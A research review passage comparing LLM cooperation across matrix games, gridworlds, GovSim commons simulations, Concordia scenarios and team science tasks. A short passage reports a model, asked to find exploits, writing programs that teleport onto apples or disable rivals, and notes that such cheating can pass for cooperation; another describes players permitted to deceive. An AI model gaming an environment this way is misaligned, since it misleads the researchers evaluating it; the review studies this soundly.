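Some gridworlds include a choice that closely resembles a matrix game. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), 100 agents on a 20-by-20 map need both sugar and spice to survive. When two of them agree to trade, each can keep the deal or break it, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Other gridworlds are far less like a matrix game. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents roam a 30-by-30 map and see only the 5-by-5 area around them.

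Whether a model seems able to play at all can depend solely on the actions it is given to choose from. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest. Seven untrained copies ate no apples when they had to choose single moves, but about 77 per episode when they chose from a menu of options such as "eat apple". Claude Opus 4.8 had drafted the options from the game's source code, and a program hid any that were impossible at that moment.

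In Clean Up, the untrained copies scored zero with either kind of action. When they chose single moves, 95.8% of their 5,250 decisions were to fire the cleaning beam, but they never turned to aim it first and had nothing to eat. In a matrix game, choosing "clean" that often would be a good cooperation rate, because the choice takes effect by itself.

### Cooperative instructions in Commons Harvest

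Mosquera and colleagues ran their 2024 experiments in Commons Harvest, where a stripped tree never recovers. In most scenarios, three agents shared the map. The researchers prompted the agents to be cooperative or selfish, or gave them no personality, and ran ten simulations of each scenario.

Agents without a personality earned the most reward, followed by the selfish ones, and the cooperative ones earned the least. Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to attacks. A successful attack removes a player for five steps, which can protect a tree from overharvesting, and the cooperative agents rarely attacked. They therefore seem the most cooperative if attacking counts as defection, but the least cooperative if cooperation is measured by the group's reward.

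The instructions made little difference to how agents treated the last apple on a tree. When that apple was the nearest one, agents moved closer to it a similar share of the time in every scenario. But some of those apples were out of the agent's sight, which could have hidden a real difference. When there was only one tree, the cooperative agents kept it alive slightly longer but didn't earn noticeably more.

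In another scenario, two language-model agents shared the map with two bots trained with reinforcement learning to harvest greedily. The bots earned more and attacked almost five times as often as the agents. The paper's text says the agents depleted trees by taking the last apple more often than the bots did, but a figure caption says they did so less often.

Attacks are also hard to score as cooperation or defection. When the prompts warned that an agent called Pedro was selfish, the other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him alone. Leibo and colleagues counted beam use in Gathering as defection, but the attacks on Pedro look more like enforcing a rule against overharvesting.

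Mosquera and colleagues did not test their agents in a matrix game or a story. Lorè and Heydari's scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can't substitute for those tests, because each agent in Commons Harvest combined the two models. GPT-4 chose the actions, while GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflection.

### Restraint that apple counts miss

Mao and Perrault also trained small models to play, giving each agent its own adjustable weights. In Commons Harvest, training raised the team's total from about 77 apples to 98. It had a much larger effect on the trees. Untrained agents had destroyed all six patches by about step 200, while trained agents still had two or three alive at step 400. About two agents harvested while the others waited.

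This restraint is weak evidence of willingness to cooperate, because training rewarded every agent for the team's total. An agent lost no reward by leaving an apple for another agent. The agents learned to manage the patches, but their training didn't test whether they would do so at their own expense.

Individual cooperation rates can mislead too. In Clean Up, the trained agents split into cleaners and eaters. Scoring each agent by how much it cleaned would make the cleaners look generous and the eaters selfish, although all of them were following the roles that had earned the team its reward. Mao and Perrault checked this division of roles in only one training run. They used only spatial games, so we can't tell from their results whether the same models would cooperate in a game presented as a payoff table.

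### Larger models, images and coordination

In *VS-Bench*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 vision-language models the map as an image. Two of their ten games are close to the dilemmas discussed here: Coin Dilemma, a version of the Coin Game, and Monster Hunt, a version of the Stag Hunt. On a scale where random play scores 0 and ideal play 100, OpenAI's o3 scored −0.4 in Coin Dilemma and the open model InternVL3-78B scored 5.0, even though o3 was better at collecting coins. InternVL3 was more inclined to cooperate, while o3 was more self-interested.

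A score near zero in the usual Coin Game is hard to interpret, because players who ignore the colours average about zero and so do players who never reach a coin.

The models' rankings in the two games were also nearly unrelated. Based on the published scores, 47 pairs of models keep the same order in both games, 55 reverse it and 3 are tied, which gives a Kendall's tau of about −0.08. Cooperativeness may still carry over between gridworlds, since the low correlation could reflect the games' different motives for defecting, the many scores close to zero, or the use of rewards rather than cooperation rates as scores. But it would be unwise to treat either game as representative of gridworlds in general.

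None of the ten games in *VS-Bench* is a matrix game or a natural-language scenario, so comparing it with those formats requires results from other tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.6 in *VS-Bench*'s Coin Dilemma and cooperated 21% of the time in the neutral Prisoner's Dilemma of Backmann and colleagues' MoralSim. With only one shared model, we can't tell whether the two tests rank models the same way, and their scores are in different units.

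Newer models still differ in how well they work together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Szecsenyi et al., 2026) tests teams of models in Tessera, a survival world described in text, where they explore, craft and fight. The models choose every step. At the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 earned similar shares of the available reward on ordinary tasks (13.8% and 11.8%), but on tasks that needed coordination, Gemini earned 17.5% and GPT-5.4 only 4.2%.

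Most of this gap probably reflects skill, since few of the tasks reward an agent for letting its teammates down. Information matters too, since the coordination score of Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model, rose from 0.7% to 8.8% when the prompt explained the coordination rules and marked where they applied. Tessera and colleagues included no matrix game or story, but their results show a problem with comparing cooperation levels across formats, because a model can be good at a gridworld's ordinary tasks and still fail to carry out a cooperative plan.

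### Writing one program for every player

A language model can also write a program before play starts and let it choose every move. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write Python programs for Gathering and Cleanup, his version of Clean Up. Ten agents ran the same program, and the model used the results to revise the code three times. Gallego always prompted the model to maximize the agents' average reward.

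Some programs for Gathering divided the apples into territories and never fired a beam, while others included rules for chasing wounded rivals. The aggressive example came from runs where the model saw only the average reward, and the peaceful one from runs where it also saw scores for the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Counting beams would therefore give very different scores to programs written for the same game and the same stated goal.

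Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models mostly defect in one-shot matrix games and almost never mention trust or social welfare in their explanations. The peaceful programs do not necessarily contradict this, because a program that controls every player faces a different problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the average per player is 3 points if both cooperate, 2 if only one defects and 1 if both defect. A program that controls both players should therefore make them cooperate, even if its only goal is to maximize its own average.

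Gallego's follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), states explicitly that sharing one program turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem. In that study, Claude Opus 4.6 redesigned the prompts, feedback and helper functions that another model used to write its programs. The table combines results from the two studies for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Cleanup. Efficiency is the group's reward per step, and an equality of 1 means all agents received the same reward.

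| How Gemini's program was produced | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no feedback | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Feedback on average reward | 1.79 | 0.13 |
| Feedback on reward and social measures | 2.75 | 0.54 |
| Process redesigned to raise the total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 |
| Process redesigned to help the worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 |

The same model produced a highly unequal group in one set-up and an almost perfectly equal one in another. Claude always added a fairness mechanism, usually a cleaning rota, when the aim was to help the worst-off agent, but never when the aim was to raise the total. Comparisons between the two studies are rough, because the second study's hand-designed starting process averaged only 1.93. Still, these scores reflect the whole process and its aim at least as much as Gemini's disposition.

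Programs can also cheat in ways that a payoff table doesn't allow. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it wrote programs that teleported onto apples or disabled rivals. Some of these attacks improved the social measures too, so a researcher relying on those measures could mistake cheating for cooperation.

Neither study included a matrix game or a story. For a fair comparison, researchers would also have to tell the model in the matrix game that its choice applies to every player.

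### The same model in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, come closest to a direct test. They had one model, Kimi-K2, write programs for both the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. Separate players could read each other's code and revised their programs over ten rounds. Some players aimed to maximize their own payoff. Others had the same goal but had to avoid deception and exploitation, and a third group was allowed to deceive.

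The goals affected the programs similarly in both games. Players allowed to deceive attempted exploitation the most, while the cooperative ones mostly defended themselves. This is some evidence that a strategy can carry over from a matrix game to a gridworld. However, GPT-4o classified the programs after reading the players' own descriptions of their strategies, so those descriptions may account for part of the agreement.

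The two games produced different outcomes when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which types that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive players. They suggest that tit-for-tat helped the cooperative players there because it is effective and easy to program, while a good Coin Game strategy also has to handle movement. The programs did become simpler over time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and mostly more complex in the Coin Game.

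This is direct evidence about one model, but it compares payoffs rather than cooperation rates. We can't infer from it whether Kimi-K2 cooperates equally often in both games, or whether different models would rank in the same order in both.

### Intentions, programs and single steps

Suppose a model's stated intention in the token-collecting Prisoner's Dilemma is to collect only green tokens. That intention scores 100% for cooperation. A program the model writes might also score 100% by avoiding every red token. But if the model chooses each step itself, it may pick up a red token on the way and meet its partner with three green tokens and one red, which scores 75%.

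Small lapses can also add up. If a model spares a tree's last apple 95% of the time and faces that choice 20 times, the tree has only a 36% chance of surviving (0.95²⁰). If a program with a fixed rule against taking the last apple made those choices instead, the tree would always survive, even though the program's individual choices are only slightly more cooperative than the model's.

*Hypothetical Minds* illustrates the gap between plans and movement. Its GPT-4 agent guesses its partner's strategy, writes a plan in words and picks subgoals, which a pathfinding program carries out. In the token game, the agent often understood its partner well but walked across the map for tokens even though it had started near others. A reinforcement-learning method earned more overall, probably because it collected tokens more efficiently. The agent's design also affected cooperation. Simpler language-model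 agents fell into cycles of alternating defection with a tit-for-tat partner, while the full version avoided these cycles by being more forgiving. The study has no score for the agent in a plain matrix game.

Researchers can separate these effects by using the same format at both levels. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), models described a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in words, and the researchers had it converted into a program. A similar program could play the gridworld. In some matches, the researchers also switched each player's choice 10% of the time, so a player that always meant to cooperate would do so in only about 90% of rounds. Similar noise in the matrix game could imitate clumsy movement in the gridworld. If a model's matrix score falls to its gridworld score once its choices go wrong as often as its moves do, poor execution may explain the difference.

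## Do game scores predict conduct in long language-based tasks?

Game scores are related to how well teams of language models perform in long tasks, but there is little evidence that they predict how cooperatively the models behave. The closest test is in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, where Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six economic games, then put the same models in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. But the study's outcomes were the accuracy, quality and completeness of the reports, which don't show whether the models cooperated, since a team can write a bad report even if no member defects.

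### The six games

The models came from 12 families and had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters. In every game, two groups of five players each picked a number from 0 to 10.

| Game | What the number means | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | Effort, at 1 point per unit. Everyone earns twice the lowest effort. | 10 |
| Common pool | Tokens taken from a pool of 100. The rest triples and is split equally. | 0 |
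| Common pool with sanctions | The same, but a player can pay 1 token to cost a group member 2. | 0 |
| Collective risk | Tokens given per round. If the total after ten rounds is below 100, everyone may lose their savings. | About 1 |
| O-Ring | Units withdrawn from a shared pool to do one's own job well, at 1 point per unit. | 6 |
| Public goods | Tokens given to the group's pot, which doubles and is split within the group. | 10 |

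The O-Ring game produced the most consistent results, and its scores are easy to misread. A player who withdraws w units works at quality w/10. Each team's output is

1,000 × (share of the 200-unit pool that is left) × (product of the five members' qualities).

If both teams reach 50, every player earns 20 points, minus whatever they withdrew. When everyone withdraws 6 units, output is 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵, or about 54, and each player ends up with 14 points. When everyone withdraws 5, output is only 23 and each player loses 5 points. When everyone withdraws 10, the teams succeed but each player keeps only 10 points. Withdrawing more helps the group up to 6 units each and wastes points beyond that, so a high score doesn't simply indicate selfishness.

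### Science on a shared budget

The four science tasks used synthetic data with known answers: animal populations, faulty sensors, patients' responses to treatment, and a map of natural resources. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on data, modelling, evaluation and writing. Every response and tool call cost credits from a shared budget of between $0.50 and $10, and a project that ran out of credits ended with an incomplete report. Kumar and colleagues varied the task, the team size, the prompt, the budget and whether agents could see it. They completed 17,388 runs across 3,473 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5.4-mini graded the reports.

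Agents in these projects shared a resource, as players do in the common-pool game, but they hardly faced a social dilemma. No agent had its own payoff, so none gained anything by using up the credits. A model that overspent was therefore probably planning badly rather than acting selfishly.

### From game scores to report scores

A model's average score in a game partly reflects luck in the sampled runs. The statistical model therefore has two levels. The first treats each observed average as a true tendency plus sampling error, and pulls the noisiest averages towards the mean of all models, which serves much the same purpose as correcting a correlation for unreliability. The second level predicts the reports:

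report score = baseline + β × (six game tendencies) + ability + conditions + noise.

Ability covers three benchmarks (following instructions, general knowledge and mathematics), the model's size, and whether it reasons at length before answering. Each β is the change in the report score (from 0 to 1) associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in game score. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes zero.

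| Higher score in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common-pool extraction | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043* |
| Extraction with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective-risk contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public-goods contribution | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

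Models that withdrew more in the O-Ring game wrote reports that scored worse on all three measures. Results for the other games were less consistent. For example, models that took more from the common pool wrote less accurate but higher-quality reports, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to these models producing more output at each stage.

In four of the games, cooperating clearly means putting in more effort, giving more or taking less. Of the 12 coefficients from those games, four link more cooperative play to better reports, seven link it to worse reports, and one is too uncertain to classify. So the results may help a company choose models for report-writing, but they don't support a general rule that cooperative models make better teams.

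### How firm are the coefficients?

The intervals behind these figures are too narrow because, although there are 3,473 rows of data, each game score takes only 41 values, one per model. If one model writes good reports because its developer trained it heavily on using tools, all its rows will score high, and the regression will attribute those scores to whatever that model did in the games. The usual remedy is a random effect, a separate term for each model that accounts for such differences. Kumar and colleagues included one when they analysed the games, but not in the equation that predicts the reports.

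A standard adjustment gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It multiplies an interval's width by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of rows per model (about 85 here) and ρ is the share of the unexplained variance that comes from differences between models. If ρ is 0.1, the intervals should be about three times as wide, and the link between Weakest-Link effort and accuracy would no longer be distinguishable from zero. If ρ is 0.3, they should be about five times as wide, and the link between O-Ring withdrawal and accuracy would also be indistinguishable from zero. The O-Ring results for quality and completeness would still be distinguishable from zero, although adding the missing term could also change the estimates themselves.

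The rows are also unevenly spread across models. One 7-billion-parameter Granite model has 179 rows, and Gemma 4 31B, a much stronger model, has six. Without a term for each model, the Granite model has about 30 times as much influence as Gemma.

The largest coefficients, for extraction in the two common-pool games, are the least convincing. The games are nearly the same, yet extraction has a coefficient of +0.651 for quality in one and −0.520 in the other. Kumar and colleagues think the contrast reflects how models respond to the threat of punishment. But regressions often give large opposite weights to two strongly correlated predictors, and for a model one standard deviation higher on both, the net difference in predicted quality is only +0.131. Both coefficients also shrank, to +0.418 and −0.261, in a check that estimated the game tendencies without using the reports, while the O-Ring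 coefficients changed much less.

Some game scores may not measure cooperation. Several small models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B, picked numbers close to 10 in Weakest-Link, the common pool and the collective-risk game. That makes them look cooperative in the first, greedy in the second and wasteful in the third. If they did the same in the O-Ring game, the link between that game and poor reports may exist partly because models that can't work out a game's rules also write poor reports.

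The controls for ability partly answer this. The O-Ring results hold among models with similar benchmark scores and sizes, so general ability as those benchmarks measure it can't fully explain them. But none of the controls measures skill at long tasks with tools. Kumar and colleagues call their result a predictive association, not evidence of a cause. Their further conclusion, that cooperative disposition is a distinct property of language models, needs stronger evidence.

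Even a purely predictive result could be useful, because the games are quick to run. Playing all six once took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science project, and about 20 repetitions gave stable scores. A fair test of the games as a screening tool would be to fit the coefficients on some model families and use them to predict the reports of the others.

### A prompt that changed the games more than the reports

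Models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't rule out other explanations. Kumar and colleagues also tested each model with and without theory-of-mind prompting, which asks a model to consider what the other players are thinking. In the games, the prompting moved play towards the joint optimum by 0.035, on a scale where 0 is the best outcome for the group and 1 is the selfish equilibrium.

In the science projects, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by 0.023 (interval 0.009 to 0.038) but hardly changed accuracy (+0.002) or quality (−0.001). The prompt also didn't significantly change how often teams passed work to one another in 1,159 runs that differed only in whether it was used.

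The experiment is weak evidence against the idea that whatever makes a model play cooperatively also makes it a better teammate. If that idea were true, the prompt should have improved the reports more broadly, but a shift of 0.035 is small and might have no visible effect on the reports even if games and projects were strongly linked. The experiment does show that a prompt can improve play in the games without making reports more accurate.

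Kumar and colleagues came closest to measuring cooperation in both settings when they counted cooperative and self-interested expressions in the teams' discussions. Models that played nearer the joint optimum didn't use significantly more cooperative expressions or significantly fewer self-interested ones. But word counts are a crude measure, and self-interested expressions appeared only about 0.2 times per 1,000 words, as one would expect in projects where nobody could gain by being selfish.

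### One commons problem in three stories

Agents have more opportunity to act selfishly in GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so each agent can take 10 tons every month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run counts as a success if the fishery lasts 12 months.

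GovSim includes two other scenarios with identical mathematics, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river. The table shows how many months the resource lasted, averaged over five runs, for the five models that succeeded at least once.

| | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
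| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Claude 3 Opus did best in the pasture and worst in the polluted river, where every run collapsed after the first month. Four of the ten pairs of models ranked in the same order in both scenarios and six in the opposite order, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.2. Five models and five runs are a small sample. The remaining models nearly always collapsed early whatever the story, so including them would make the rankings look more similar. Still, the rankings differed even though the incentives were identical, as they did for short stories that share a payoff table.

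Much of the difference may come from how well the models understand each scenario. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it has a single quantity to track, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass. They also gave agents a hint that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The hint prompts an agent to consider what would happen if everybody acted as it does, but it also saves the agent from having to calculate the limit. It lengthened survival by four months on average. Llama 3 70B went from one month to twelve in the fishery and on the river, but its pasture still collapsed after one month. If a model acts sustainably as soon as it knows the limit, its earlier overuse probably wasn't due to greed.

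GovSim also appears to provide the strongest evidence that a short test can predict conduct in a long task. Piatti and colleagues asked each model 150 separate questions about how much it would harvest, with no group to talk to. The share of sustainable answers explained 92% of the variation between models in how long their resource lasted.

This relationship is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions pose almost the same choice that agents face in the first month of the simulation, and one greedy month can end a run. Most models collapsed within a month or two, so a few strong ones must account for much of the relationship. The scores are also averages over the three stories, which hides reversals like that of Claude 3 Opus. A test of whether models understood the rules explained 69% of the same differences, so competence may explain both the short answers and the results of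 the long runs.

Short tests also leave out conversation. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the more successful models from talking, overuse of the resource rose by about 22%. A model's choice in a payoff table can't show whether it is good at persuading four others to use less of the resource.

GPT-4o had the highest survival rate of all the models in GovSim, yet it cooperated only 8% of the time in the neutral Prisoner's Dilemma of Backmann and colleagues' MoralSim. The two results are compatible, because catching fewer fish now can benefit even a selfish agent later, while MoralSim's scripted partners never rewarded restraint.

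Other researchers have since used GovSim. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) used the original design, with five copies of one model and three stories, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a GovSim commons to study self-government. Repeating GovSim tests whether its results are reliable, but not whether they agree with results from matrix games.

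### Cooperating with strangers

In GovSim, every agent meets copies of itself. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with unfamiliar partners. In the Concordia simulation, agents state in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language model acting as "game master" decides what happens. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for a 2024 contest. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and differed only in the code around it, such as how they stored memories or planned ahead. The contest therefore compared agent designs and doesn't show which language models are more cooperative.

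The scenarios included merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, friends choosing a pub, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants who talked before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt. Smith and colleagues ran each agent in two modes. In resident mode, copies of the agent made up most of the group, which tests whether its cooperation withstands a few outsiders. In visitor mode, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others behaved.

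An agent's score was its own return, rescaled so that 0 was the lowest possible return in a scenario and 1 the highest. Smith and colleagues designed most scenarios so that agents could do well only by finding gains for both sides. The score therefore measures how successfully an agent cooperates more than how willing it is to cooperate.

The average score was 0.426 across 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen before, but it approached 0.9 in one scenario and was far lower in others. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, perhaps because the teams had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios.

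The rankings changed a lot when the partners changed. The top five agents and a simple baseline, which had ranked 16th, played a final round against one another. The earlier leader, an agent that switched between several "expert" personalities, came last on Elo, a rating based on wins and losses. The agent that had ranked fourth, which looked for common ground while keeping track of its own profit, won. The six agents' rankings in the two rounds were almost uncorrelated (Kendall's tau of −0.07). Only 26 Elo points had separated first from fifth in the earlier round, so some reshuffling was likely. Three other ways of computing the final ranking put the earlier leader fourth, which raises tau to 0.2.

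The agents' ranking also seems to have depended on the scenario. Smith and colleagues recomputed the first-round ranking with voting methods that combine results from the separate scenarios. The eventual winner came second under one method, eighth under another and thirteenth under a third. The methods would have produced the same ranking if every scenario had ranked the agents in the same order.

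The contest tested agents at only one level of abstraction, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether its results agree with those from matrix games. Its data could support a closer comparison, because the same agents played matrix games in the reality show scenario and also took part in the strike and haggling scenarios. Correlating those scores across agents would show whether designs that do well in matrix games with conversation also do well in scenarios with less explicit payoffs.

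### Which habits carry over between tasks?

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, offer a method for testing whether a tendency persists when the task changes. They collected 345,667 records of agents doing tasks that ranged from software engineering to customer dialogue, and analysed a sample of 27,803 covering 80 models. They described each record by 211 features of the agent's actions, such as how often it plans before it acts, and 107 features of its language, such as how often it writes "we".

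The first step was to remove the effects of the task and of the software connecting the model to its tools. The regression for this step gave each model its own term, the one missing from the analysis of the science reports. A feature then had to pass three tests:

1. **Stability.** Two random halves of a model's runs on the same task give similar averages, with a reliability of at least 0.7.
2. **Consistency across tasks.** Models that score high on one task tend to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
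3. **Differences between models.** At least 10% of the remaining variance lies between models.

The first test left 179 features, the second 118 and the third 79. About a third of the features that were stable within a task did not carry over to other tasks, even though the required correlation was only 0.3. This is good evidence that agents have some lasting habits, but also that a reliable score on one task can be a poor predictor of behavior on another.

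Of the 107 language features, 48 (45%) passed all three tests, compared with 31 of the 211 action features (15%). None of the traits that Zhao and colleagues built from these features measures cooperation, since they excluded runs with several agents. Their "responsible" trait reflects the use of words such as "we", "please" and "thanks". Its correlation with how agreeable the models rated themselves in a questionnaire was −0.20, which could easily be chance.

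The same three tests would suit cooperation scores from games, simulations and team projects. Given the gap between language and action, it seems better to score what agents take, give and promise separately from how they talk. Otherwise, a model that writes politely in every task could seem consistently cooperative even if its share of the catch varied widely between commons simulations.

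## What would disagreement between levels show?

Suppose a language model cooperates in 80% of rounds when it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma as a payoff table, but in 35% of its encounters in a gridworld version. At least five explanations fit those two numbers, but the explanations predict different results if researchers change one feature of the tests.

| Explanation | What to change | Result if the explanation is right |
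|---|---|---|
| The incentives differ | Put the gridworld's measured payoffs into the table | The matrix score moves towards 35% |
| The model can't carry out its intention | Tell it to cooperate in the gridworld | It still cooperates far less than 100% of the time |
| The answer format drives the score | Swap the labels and the order of the options | The score changes with the swap |
| The model recognises a famous game or a test | Change the payoffs so that the textbook play is wrong | It keeps playing the textbook way |
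| The disposition depends on the situation | Add the same feature, such as a binding promise, at both levels | Cooperation shifts the same way at both levels |

Disagreement between levels can have more than one cause at once. A model may navigate a gridworld poorly and also favour the option labelled A, so it makes sense to check the effects of skill and format before drawing conclusions about its disposition.

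### The incentives differ

If the gridworld has a lower self-interest level than the matrix game, the model has more reason to defect in the gridworld, and matching the payoffs should shrink the gap in cooperation. But this explanation applies only to models that respond to incentives, and many respond to some incentives and not to others.

Huynh and colleagues had one model play a shared-pool game with five scripted partners, varying how much the partners gave and how likely a catastrophe was if the pool missed its target. For four of the five models, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions. Risk explained at most 5%, even counting its interaction with partner type. For a player who always made the most profitable choice, risk would have explained half the variation. If a matrix game and a gridworld differed only in the size of such a risk, these four models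 should score about the same in both, so a large gap would need another explanation.

The goal stated in the prompt is also part of the incentives. In a neutrally worded version with no risk, where any contribution was wasted, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave away 18 of its 40 units. It gave 0.3 units when the prompt added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". Grok 4.20 hardly changed, giving 39.8 units without the sentence and 36.7 with it. A gap between levels may therefore disappear for some models when both prompts state the same goal.

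Even identical numbers may not amount to identical stakes, as *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues. 

On this view, agents have a real stake in a payoff only if it persists from one interaction to the next and limits what they can do later. In a gridworld, for example, an agent that another player knocks out can be unable to harvest for a while. In a matrix game, losing points usually doesn't change the next round. To separate the effect of real stakes from that of the extra arithmetic of tracking a balance, the paper proposes showing agents the same running balance in two versions of a task and letting it restrict their choices in only one.

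### The model can't carry out its intention

Researchers can estimate the effect of skill by running the gridworld twice more, once with an instruction to cooperate and once with an instruction to defect. Suppose the model cooperates in 40% of encounters when told to cooperate and in 5% when told to defect, because it sometimes picks up the wrong tokens by accident. Its skill-adjusted score is

(actual − told to defect) / (told to cooperate − told to defect) = (35 − 5) / (40 − 5) ≈ 86%.

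The model covered 86% of the range it could reach. In the payoff table it only has to name an option, so the two instructions would probably produce scores near 100% and 0%, leaving its adjusted score there at 80%. Poor skill therefore explained most of the 45-point gap. If the model had reached 90% when told to cooperate, its adjusted score would have been 30/85, or 35%, and poor skill would have explained little of the gap.

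The adjusted score is less precise than the three rates used to calculate it. Its 95% interval runs from about 50% to above 100% with 100 independent encounters per condition, and from about 74% to 97% with 1,000.

The closest published parallel comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They had models build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely. Their score is

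(actual result − result of random play) / (best result the model's abilities allow − result of random play).

One study tested models on separate subtasks, such as measuring one block, and used the results to simulate the tower each model would build if it used those abilities fully. Most models did worse than their simulated result. Many measured a block reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

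This is a problem for the simpler method of telling a model to cooperate, because the model may not perform as well as it can. Suppose it collects the right tokens 80% of the time and reaches its partner 75% of the time when each is its only task. If the two steps are independent, it should do both 60% of the time. With 60% as the ceiling, the adjusted score falls from 86% to 30/55, or 55%, and skill explains much less of the gap.

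Researchers can also look for an agent's plans in its internal activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with probes, and warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a missing goal. If a probe reliably detected a plan to collect green tokens in an agent that arrives with red ones, that would be good evidence of poor execution.

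A model can struggle to act on what it knows, even in a payoff table. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open-weight models play repeated two-option games with random payoffs against opponents who followed a fixed strategy. They used probes to decode each model's estimate of its opponent's strategy. In about 95% of games, the best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. For GPT-5.4 mini, they had to rely on what the model reported, and the gap largely closed with two options but reopened with three. The games weren't designed as social dilemmas, but the result gives reason to expect more such failures in a gridworld, which has many more possible actions.

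### The answer format drives the score

A model may pick an option because of its label or its position in the list. The best evidence that such habits can dominate a psychological test comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 language models a personality inventory and a set of tests of risk-taking, and described each answer with the equation

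x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the respondent's bias and ε is noise. The value of k is +1 if a high answer indicates the trait and −1 if it indicates the opposite. For neuroticism, k is +1 for "I worry about things" and −1 for "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier with θ = 4 and no bias answers 4 to the first and 2 to the second. A model with an average θ of 3 and a bias of +1 answers 4 to both.

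Respondents' average answers to the two kinds of question correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. Across the five personality traits, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 for 20,993 people, and between +0.61 and +0.81 for the models. Meyer and colleagues calculate the share of variation due to bias as (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9–16% for people and 81–90% for the models.

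The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but still biased. The study covered only personality and risk. It included behavioural tasks, such as choices between lotteries, but no cooperation games, so the share of bias in a social dilemma could be quite different.

Researchers can easily apply the same method to a dilemma by running four versions that differ only in which letter means "cooperate" and whether that option comes first. The cooperation rates below are invented.

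| | Cooperative option listed first | Cooperative option listed second |
|---|---|---|
| **A means cooperate** | 95% | 85% |
| **B means cooperate** | 55% | 45% |

The average over all four versions is 70%, which is the best estimate of the model's tendency to cooperate. The model cooperates 90% of the time when A is the cooperative letter and 50% when B is. Its preference for A therefore moves the score by 20 points in either direction, and its preference for the first option moves it by 5. A researcher who ran only the top-left version would have reported 95%.

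Both swaps are necessary because some models favour a position and others favour a particular label. In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024), Llama-3-8B tended to choose the first label. The models that Sobotka and colleagues tested favoured the letter A wherever it appeared.

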